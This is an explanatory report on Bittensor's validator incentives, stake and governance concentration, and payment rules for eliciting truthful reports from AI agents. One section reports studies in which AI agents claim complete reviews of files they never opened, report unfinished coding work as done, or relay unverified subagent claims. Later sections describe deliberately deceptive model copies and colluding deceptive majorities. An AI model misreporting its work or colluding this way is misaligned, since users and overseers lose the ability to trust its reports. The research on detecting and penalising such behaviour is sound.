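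The calculation is the same whatever the reason for validator 3's high score. Validator 3 may secretly own miner A, or it may be the only validator that repeated the search and found that miner A was right about a flaw. With the first set of stakes, the rule would clip the score in either case, even though the score is correct in the second. Yuma Consensus protects against dishonest validators who hold a minority of the stake, but it does not ensure that the scores are accurate.

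The protection is incomplete because a zero from a minority still counts in the sum, even though it cannot lower a good miner's cap. A validator with 25% of the stake can cut a miner's total by up to a quarter by giving it a zero, but the validator then loses its own bond with that miner.

### How large a dishonest minority can be

Bittensor tested the rule in simulated networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. The honest side gave every miner the score it deserved, while the dishonest side acted as one group and chose whichever scores suited it. The question was whether honest validators and miners would earn enough to keep their share of the stake. That depends on how much of the useful work they do, and on how widely individual weights vary:

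| Variation in weights (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | Share of useful work that honest participants must do to keep 60% of the stake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 73% |

Opinions within a subnet typically vary by 20% to 40%. At 40% variation, a group with 40% of the stake that does at least 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time. An attacker can therefore start with less than half the stake, and needs to do less useful work where opinions differ more.

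Changing κ does not help much. At 0.6, the rule gives no protection unless honest validators hold at least 60% of the stake, and at 0.4, smaller groups can get their scores accepted. The bond penalty has a modest effect. Removing it raises the honest side's required share of the work from 73% to 78% when variation is highest.

All of these results assume that honest validators score correctly. They show how well correct scores survive manipulation, but not how often honest validators are right.

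### Why rewarding agreement invites copying

In the first example, validator 2 earned the most per unit of stake because its weights of 0.3 and 0.7 equalled the two caps, so clipping removed nothing. A validator that read the published weights and submitted 0.3 and 0.7 without looking at any reports would earn just as much per unit of stake, 11% more than validator 1.

Bittensor's developers call this weight copying. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), published by the Opentensor Foundation, which then led the project, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator earns the most in a single round by matching the consensus. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, many large copiers computed the stake-weighted median from the published weights and earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator.

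Copying makes scores less informative as well as unfair. Bad miners keep their income longer, and new miners with better methods wait longer for recognition. If 60 validators give the same score, a reader of the ledger might assume that all 60 checked the work, when perhaps three did and the rest copied them.

The foundation's remedy was commit-reveal. Each validator first publishes a commitment to its weights and reveals them only after a set delay, so a copier has to work from old scores. The foundation tested delays of up to about a day, using about two days of real weights from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest consensus available to it.

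The results depend on what a copier could earn by delegating its stake instead. Holders of TAO, Bittensor's currency, can delegate their stake to a validator, which by default keeps 18% of what that stake earns. A copier therefore earns more by delegating only if copying earns less than 82% of what a typical validator earns per unit of stake.

| Copier's earnings per unit of stake, relative to the median validator | Consequence | Subnets |
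|---|---|---|
| Always above 100% | Copying beats honest work and attracts delegated stake | 10 |
| Between 82% and 100% with a long enough delay | The copier loses delegators but has no reason to stop | 20 |
| 82% or less | The copier would do better to delegate | 0 |

The comparison also leaves out the cost of evaluating miners, which honest validators pay and copiers avoid, so a copier that earns 95% as much may still make a larger profit. On the subnets where commit-reveal worked, the delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. Long delays hurt new miners, which may be removed from the subnet before validators' scores for them take effect, so the paper advises subnet owners to protect new miners from removal for longer.

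A second working paper, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), changes how bonds are smoothed. Its method, liquid alpha, sets a separate smoothing rate for each miner according to its consensus score, instead of using one rate for all. This is meant to give more of the reward to validators who notice a change first. In a simulation with three validators and four miners, one miner's performance rose and a copier followed the consensus five rounds late. After a large rise, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of the validators' earnings from 0.71% to 0.53%. After a small rise, it cut the share by only 6%, and from the eighth round onwards it helped the copier.

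Tests on real weights gave better results, at least for the eight subnets the paper lists. On two of them, the delay needed to make copying less profitable than honest validation fell from 15 rounds to 7. But the foundation chose the best setting for each subnet using the same three days of data it used to measure the improvement. The list also omits subnets where neither method was enough.

By August 2026, commit-reveal used time-lock encryption, which makes the weights readable automatically after the delay. In the 2024 version, a validator had to send a second message, and its old weights stayed in force if it didn't. Bittensor recommends that subnet owners turn on commit-reveal and claims that it makes copying impossible, but concedes on the same page that if the ranking of miners hardly changes, "nothing can prevent weight copying". For such subnets, it suggests a newer version of liquid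 alpha to remove copiers. On the imagined vulnerability subnet, the same few miners might well stay on top for months, and last week's scores would then be nearly as useful to a copier as today's.

These remedies also leave validators earning less when they report an error that everyone else missed. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* mentions two alternatives: occasional test tasks with known answers, and peer prediction, a family of payment rules meant to make honest reports pay best even when nobody can check them.

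### Concentration of stake and reward

The guarantee against a dishonest minority offers little protection if a few participants hold most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined how stake and rewards were distributed on all 64 subnets active at the time. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they have an interest in how Bittensor compares. They used 6.7 million daily records of stake, reward and performance for 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025.

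| | Median subnet | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stake held by the richest 1% of wallets | 90% | 38% to nearly 100% |
| Share of rewards received by the top 1% of wallets | 24% | 12% to 57% |

On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Such a group would be in the same position as validator 3 with its majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

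The first row somewhat overstates the problem, because most wallets belonged to miners and only validators' stake counts in the scoring. But among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake on the median subnet, and one operator may control several wallets.

Lui and Sun then calculated how strongly stake, performance and reward were correlated with one another on each subnet. A correlation of 1 means that two of them rise exactly in line, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

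| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

They conclude that stake determines rewards far more than quality does. Stake does determine validators' rewards by design, since the formula multiplies a validator's weights by its stake. The claim is doubtful for miners, because a miner's own stake appears nowhere in the formula for its pay. The correlation may instead arise because successful miners leave their earnings staked.

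A bigger weakness is that the study measures performance by agreement, not quality. For validators, the measure is how closely their weights match the consensus. For miners, it is trust, which Bittensor currently defines as the share of a miner's stake-weighted total that remains after clipping. In the first example, miner A's trust is 0.26 / 0.41 = 63%. A miner that every validator scores at 0.01, or nearly worthless, has a trust of 100%. Under that definition, trust would correlate only weakly with pay even if every score measured quality perfectly. The study is therefore good evidence that stake was concentrated, but it cannot show whether better work earned more.

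The same problem affects the remedies that Lui and Sun tested for miners' pay. Replacing the existing ranking with trust raised the correlation between performance and reward by 0.36, but it would give the nearly worthless miner the highest score. Two milder changes, which kept the ranking and adjusted each reward for trust, raised the correlation by at most 0.04 and 0.009.

Their proposal against concentration is more promising. It ignores any stake above the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets do not exceed. When they recalculated past data with this cap, a majority required about 20% of wallets instead of 1% to 2%. But the calculation uses the existing wallets, and a large holder that expected the cap could divide its stake among many new ones (Sybil identities), leaving the cap with little effect.

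The data end the day before a major upgrade in February 2025. Before the upgrade, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the new issuance each subnet received. Since then, each subnet's share has depended on the amount of TAO that holders stake in it. The number of subnets has also doubled, so the concentration figures may no longer hold.

### Who controls the ledger

On Bittensor, a majority of a subnet's stake controls the subnet's scores, but a different group writes the ledger. Lui and Sun therefore go too far in comparing a majority of stake on Bittensor to a majority of computing power on Bitcoin, which lets an attacker reverse transactions.

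According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only approved block producers, called authorities, can add blocks, and a block becomes final when authorities with more than two thirds of the voting weight agree on it. Anyone can run a computer that verifies the ledger, but neither doing so nor owning TAO gives them a say in what goes on it. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a collection of disclosures about crypto projects, reports that the Rao Foundation alone runs the authorities' machines. Someone who anchors a log on this ledger is therefore relying mainly on that foundation, much as they would on a timestamping authority.

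An even smaller group can change the software. Bittensor's *Governance* describes a "Triumvirate" made up of the holders of three Opentensor Foundation keys. Any two of the three can approve an upgrade, and TAO holders have no vote. Blockworks adds that the foundation employs the key holders and has not published their names. Two unnamed people can therefore replace the formula that divides the tokens, even if that formula protects against a dishonest minority.

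### Covenant AI's departure

This concentration of power became a public dispute on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI, a major developer of subnets, announced that it was leaving. The company was known for Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that it had trained over the internet with participants who needed no prior approval. As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of punishing the company and of keeping authority over a network that claims to be decentralised. Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) sets out both accounts:

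| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended the issue of tokens to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running, and this affected issuance as any holder's sale would |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored the power |
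| He withdrew support for Covenant's infrastructure without consent | He did not know what this referred to |
| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he cannot trade unseen |

Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he effectively controls the three upgrade keys. TAO fell 15% on the day Covenant announced its exit. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant then sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million. Nearly all the coverage comes from the crypto press, and BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* ("Serious allegations against Bittensor") noted that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations.

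Bittensor's own documentation is better evidence about who controls the network. It supports Dare's general complaint, since a few people can change the rules without a vote, but it does not show that Steeves directs them. Blockworks reports that he stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026 and now develops the core software at the Rao Foundation. Outsiders cannot tell how much influence he has over the key holders as long as they are anonymous.

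The ledger could settle part of the dispute. It records stakes and rewards, so an investigator who knew which accounts belonged to Steeves could compare the dates of his sales with the fall in Covenant's rewards. It does not record why he sold or who could delete messages in a chat channel.

### Planned changes

Bittensor plans to replace the approved authorities with block producers backed by TAO holders' stake. It expects to do this within roughly a year but gives no fixed date. In June 2026, Steeves published a roadmap with a target of full decentralisation by around December 2027.

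Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would also take direct control of upgrades away from the Triumvirate. A group of up to 20 appointed members would submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. Approved proposals would then go to up to 32 reviewers, half of them large stakeholders and half owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The reviewers would normally have one to two days to vote, and a proposal would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it.

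Large stakeholders used to vote in a senate, which Bittensor has removed from the software. The new system, not yet in use as of mid-2026, would give people outside the foundation a veto, but the seats would go to those who already hold the most stake or own the most valuable subnets. Until the reviewers' seats are filled, the second stage would place no check on the Triumvirate.

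## Rewarding true reports when the truth is hard to check

Bittensor pays validators for agreeing with one another, so copying a score can earn as much as working one out. A client would rather pay for reports that are true. How well it can do so depends on when, if ever, someone can check the report:

| When can someone check? | Method | What the client relies on in place of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
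| At once, with a program | Formal conditions, such as a test suite | The condition captures what the client wants, and the data it refers to is genuine |
| Later, when events reveal the answer | Scoring rules for stated probabilities | Someone records the outcome correctly, whatever the agent said |
| Never, or only at great expense | Peer prediction, which compares agents' reports with one another | The agents investigate separately and do not make the same mistakes |
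| For a random sample of reports | Spot checks by a trusted party | The checker is right, and the agent has enough to lose |

### Agents claim work they have not done

Agents misreport their work even without being given a reason to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fit in every model's context window. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs.

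| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, ranging from 59% to 96% across models. False claims of a complete review also hid real problems, because the agents that made them missed the defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file.

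The study makes no claim about intent. A program measured which files the agents had read, but a single AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified their claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) criticises research on unreliable agent reports for relying almost entirely on expert review or one model's judgement, and that criticism applies to this study's classification of claims.

Users also notice false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that people had described online, and in 679 cases (10.3%) the agent had misrepresented what it did. In one case, the agent said it had updated 15 files but had left one unchanged. People mostly post about jobs that went wrong, so 10.3% is not the rate for all jobs.

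Agents can pass on false claims as well as make them. Anthropic writes in its documentation, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The hired agent does the same if it reports the search agent's "nothing found" as "none".

A reliable log of file accesses would have exposed all 409 false claims of a complete review, because the agents' own records contradicted them. It would not help with an agent that opened every file but misjudged what it read.

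### Conditions that a program can check

Some work can be checked directly. If an agent claims to have proved a theorem and writes the proof in a formal language, a program can verify each step. If it claims to have repaired some code, the client can run tests. The client then doesn't need to know who did the work, which model they used or whether they were honest.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes to extend this to the actions of agents:

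1. The client, or whoever sets the policy, writes the condition as a logical formula.
2. A compiler turns the formula into equations between polynomials.
3. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies the equations.
4. The receiving system checks the proof before it lets the action take effect.

The translation gives a true statement the value 0 and a false one a positive value. The statement *t* = *t*′ becomes (*t* − *t*′)², "A and B" becomes the sum of the two values, and "A or B" becomes their product. Suppose the client allows its agent to buy only security reports (product code 3), and only from seller 1 or seller 2. For an order with code *c* and seller *s*, the value is

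(*c* − 3)² + (*s* − 1)² × (*s* − 2)².

A security report from seller 2 gives 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the order is valid. The same report from seller 4 gives 0 + 9 × 4 = 36, so that order is invalid. Because no term can be negative, one violation cannot cancel out another. A spending limit needs a separate range check, which gives 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it isn't.

A proof of inference shows which model produced an output. Gabbay's certificate shows that the output meets a given condition, whichever model produced it, and the verifier does not have to repeat the work. It can also keep some of the evidence secret, because it proves only that suitable private data exists. But if the condition is only "there is a database answer that lists no flaw in version 4.2", the hired agent can make up such an answer, keep it private and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the condition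 must also require the database's signature and a recent date.

A correct answer can fail the check if its supporting steps are missing. In one of Gabbay's examples, the certificate for 2² = 4 must also contain 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2. Gabbay has worked out the mathematics of the design but reports no proving times and lists benchmarks as future work.

Even a fast and flawless version would prove only the condition somebody wrote down. Gabbay stresses that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise or that the compiler was free of bugs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the request was tracking, so the changes never reached the request. The tests were accurate, but none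 of them checked delivery. Various forms of overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

For the library report, a usable condition might be "each of these three databases returned a signed answer on Tuesday with no entry for version 4.2". Someone still has to choose the databases and decide whether a minor flaw counts. The condition is also subject to the oracle problem, because the proof cannot show that the databases are complete.

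### When the truth comes out later

No program can determine today whether someone will publish a flaw in version 4.2 within six months. The client can instead ask the agent for a probability, wait, and pay according to what happened. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an agent earns the most, on average, by stating the probability it believes.

The squared error is one such rule. The agent states a probability *r*. The outcome *x* is 1 if a flaw appears and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's penalty is (*r* − *x*)². If the agent believes the probability is *p*, it expects a penalty of

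*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The agent cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only if *r* = *p*. For an agent with a belief of 0.8:

| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The formula matters because, as the last column shows, the agent does best by claiming to be certain when the penalty is the plain distance between *r* and *x*.

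A scoring rule can also make searching for flaws worthwhile. Suppose one version in ten is flawed. An agent that never searches and always states 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.09. An agent that searches, misses 5% of flaws and raises no false alarms reduces this to about 0.005. Since a search costs 4 dollars, the penalty has to be at least 4 / 0.085 = 47 dollars per unit of squared error. At that penalty, an agent that wrongly rules out a flaw loses 47 dollars, almost five times its fee, so it must leave a deposit until the outcome is known.

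The rule rewards an agent for stating the probability that a flaw will be recorded, which can differ from the probability that it exists. Suppose only half of all flaws come to light and the contract treats the rest as "no flaw". An agent that is certain of a flaw then does best by stating 0.5. Voiding unsettled cases doesn't solve this, because only the cases where a flaw came to light would then count. The client needs someone who can establish the truth equally well whether or not there is a flaw.

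### Scoring one agent against another

If the truth never comes out, a report may have to be judged against what other agents say. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser based a payment rule on this comparison in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), which introduced peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh summarise it in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) as using proper scoring rules to reward reports that predict other agents' reports.

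Suppose two agents separately investigate a question to which "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If agent 1 finds "yes", the chance that agent 2 also finds "yes" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The payment rule could work like this:

1. Agent 1 reports "yes" or "no".
2. The rule converts "yes" into a forecast of 68% that agent 2 will say "yes", and "no" into a forecast of 32%.
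3. Agent 2 reports, and agent 1 pays a penalty equal to the squared error of its forecast.

If agent 2 is honest, agent 1 expects a penalty of 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for a false one. The same holds with the roles reversed, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that it does require a common prior, which means everyone starts with the same probabilities for what each agent will find. The payment rule also uses those probabilities, here the 68% and the 32%.

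Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both agents always say "yes" without looking, each one's 68% forecast of "yes" is always followed by a "yes", so the penalty is 0.32² = 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest work. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two agents, one yes-or-no question and no information beyond their answers, every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff.

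In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each agent gives its own answer and predicts how the others will answer. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits it as the first such method to work without the designer knowing the probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that its guarantee requires a very large number of agents per question. Hiring hundreds of agents to check one 10-dollar report would not be worthwhile. A later version works for small groups, but agents who always give the same answer earn the maximum reward.

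### Subtracting agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution is to use several tasks. Agents that always say "yes" agree about everything, including unrelated questions. Agents that investigate agree more often about the same question than about different ones. The rule therefore pays for agreement on a shared task and subtracts the agreement between the two agents' reports on separate tasks:

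| What both agents do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on unrelated tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Investigate and report the opposite | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

The rule can use as few as three tasks. For example, both agents might report on version 4.2 of the library, while only agent 1 reports on a second library and only agent 2 reports on a third. Each agent earns a point if the reports on version 4.2 match and loses a point if the other two reports match.

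No strategy in this model pays more than honest work, but two agents that both invert their findings earn the same, since only the labels have changed. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a trusted agent can prevent this. If each task has even a small chance of being reported on by an honest and reasonably accurate agent, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium, even if nobody knows who the trusted agent is. The proofs assume that agents are right at least half the time when they try and that they do not know who their peer is, so they cannot collude.

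Shnayder and colleagues extend the method to questions with more than two answers, such as the severity of a flaw. For each pair of answers they compute

Δ_ij = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*),

the probability that the agents find *i* and *j* on the same task, minus the probability that they would do so on unrelated tasks. The rule treats two answers as agreeing if Δ is positive. If one agent's "high" often goes with another's "critical", that pair earns the point too. The designer has to know only the signs of these numbers, and can estimate them from reports if there are enough tasks. No strategy then pays more than honesty, and any strategy that avoids the work pays strictly less. But agents may be able to blur "high" and "critical" without losing money. The researchers looked at 104 questions from online courses in which students graded one another, and this problem arose in about half.

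The incentive is weak when one answer is much more common than the other. If one library version in ten is flawed, two careful agents that each miss 5% of flaws score 0.16 points on average, so a point must be worth about 25 dollars to cover the 4-dollar cost of a search. If one version in a hundred is flawed, they average 0.018 points, and a point must be worth about 224 dollars. An honest agent can also lose a whole point by bad luck, so it needs a reserve worth at least one point.

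All of these rules assume that an agent cares about its report only because of the payment. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. If the developer of the flawed library pays the hired agent 100 dollars to report "none", the reward for honesty also has to exceed that amount.

### Two copies of the same model

If both agents in the yes-or-no example run the same model and make exactly the same errors, each is still right 80% of the time. They agree on every shared task and on half of unrelated tasks, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is almost three times the 0.18 that equally accurate independent agents score.

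Two agents that are always right would also score 0.5, so the rule cannot distinguish perfect agents from identical flawed ones. It also penalises an operator for switching to a different model, even a somewhat better one, if its competitors keep the old one. On Bittensor, weight copying has the same effect as running the same model, because copying the scores also copies their errors.

Agents can earn rewards by basing their reports on an irrelevant cue, which Shnayder and colleagues call the problem of unintended signals. Students who grade essays could judge them by length, and people who label pictures could go by the colour of the top-left pixel. In the library case, two agents could answer "yes" for even version numbers and "no" for odd ones. They would agree on every shared task and on half of unrelated ones, and would earn 0.5 without doing any of the work. Honest work earns more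 only if the intended observations are more strongly correlated than any cue the agents might use instead, and a client usually cannot verify that.

### How often models share errors

Different models from different companies would be a good safeguard if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford (Helm) and one by the AI platform Hugging Face:

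| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Pairs of models that err on a question choose the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An operator that picks the best available model may therefore be picking the one whose errors are most like those of other models.

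Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested, from two companies, got the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The paper treats this comparison as exploratory, and one of its results, based on 12 shared errors, is not statistically significant.

Models trained separately can still make the same errors, because some wrong answers are common to almost all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with what the other models' errors on the same question would predict, which helps to identify models that are unusually alike. A payment rule that rewards agreement pays agents for shared errors whatever their cause.

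The percentages in the table do not measure the damage to peer prediction. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on only 4% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions instead of 33%, their total agreement rises only from 65.3% to 66.4%. Being wrong on the same questions matters far more. On yes-or-no questions two wrong agents always agree, and if the agents in the earlier example were both wrong on 10% of tasks instead of 4%, their score would rise from 0.18 to 0.30. A client that wants to use peer prediction should measure how often the agents are both wrong on questions with known answers.

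### Experiments with language models

Two agents rarely write the same report word for word, so simple agreement is of little use for free text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure instead how far one answer helps to predict another. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of agent 2's answer with and without seeing agent 1's. Agent 1's score is

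log P(answer 2 | answer 1) − log P(answer 2).

An honest and informative answer should make the other answer less surprising. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes a related score that works through any model's ordinary interface, which often doesn't provide the probabilities needed to measure this surprise.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the model without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079, and an expert with only 135 million parameters helped score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

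The scores are less reliable for judging individual answers. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same question, the honest one scored higher in 44% to 81% of cases, depending on the models. The researchers find that the method resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the agents, because a weak expert has to rely on what it reads. The comparison of honest and deceptive copies fits this finding only loosely, since an expert nearly five times the size of the agents did about as well (81%) as one about an eighth of their size (80%).

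The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The library report depends more on looking things up than on reasoning, so it may be closer to the subjects where the method did badly.

The theory does not cover collusion. In one test with four agents, a single deceptive agent scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, an agent that switched from deception to honesty still generally improved its score, even when most of the others were deceptive. On an open network, however, one operator can create a deceptive majority using Sybil identities, and the client cannot count on having the right expert.

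The formal guarantee assumes either that all the models share a prior or that there are many agents and experts whose priors come from one population. Even then, it covers only whether an agent reports its own answer. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they can all be honest and predict one another well but still be wrong. The scoring takes little compute, about 20 to 80 hours of GPU time for about 37,000 questions, or a few seconds each. For a report like the one on version 4.2, the main expense would be paying a second agent to repeat the search.

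### What a trusted checker adds

A client that can establish the truth for some reports could use those checks alone or combine them with peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares the two approaches. With checks alone, an agent's pay depends on how its report compares with the truth if the report is checked, and is fixed otherwise. For all the general-purpose peer-prediction rules the paper examined, this approach needed no more checks than the combination, and often fewer.

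The example with even and odd version numbers shows why. Suppose a trusted party, which is always right, takes the place of the peer in a share *c* of comparisons. Honest agents score 0.18 against each other and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 against the truth. Agents that use the version number score 0.5 against each other and 0 against the truth. Honesty pays better only if

0.18(1 − *c*) + 0.3*c* > 0.5(1 − *c*),

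which requires the trusted party to check more than 51% of reports. If agents earn points only on checked reports, the version-number trick earns nothing at any rate of checking. Two agents that run the same model also stop earning a premium for their shared mistakes, because each gets credit only for its own accuracy.

Dasgupta and Ghosh reach a more optimistic result, that the smallest chance of a trusted agent is enough, because in their model an agent that makes no effort can only guess and so has no cue to share with its peer. AI agents can easily run the same model or follow the same shortcut, so the more pessimistic assumption, that such agents may share a cue, is safer.

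Dasgupta and Ghosh also argue that random checks waste effort when they are frequent enough to motivate people. For the library report, whether they do depends on the deposit, under the earlier condition for sampled re-runs. An agent that always answers "none" is wrong 9.5 percentage points more often than a careful one, so with a deposit of 400 dollars the client needs to check about one report in ten (4 / (0.095 × 400) = 10.5%). At 8 dollars per check, this adds 84 cents to the price of each report, whereas peer prediction would require a second 4-dollar search every time.

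The checker must establish the truth independently, and another AI model may not be able to. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated those more accurate. It also often inflated scores most for models from its own company. Shared errors are the greatest problem when a checker re-runs the hired agent's work with the same model, because an honest re-run reproduces them. A checker for the library report should instead search other databases or have a security specialist examine the code. Where no such check is possible at any price, peer prediction may be the best option left, and the client should choose agents whose models and sources differ as much as possible.
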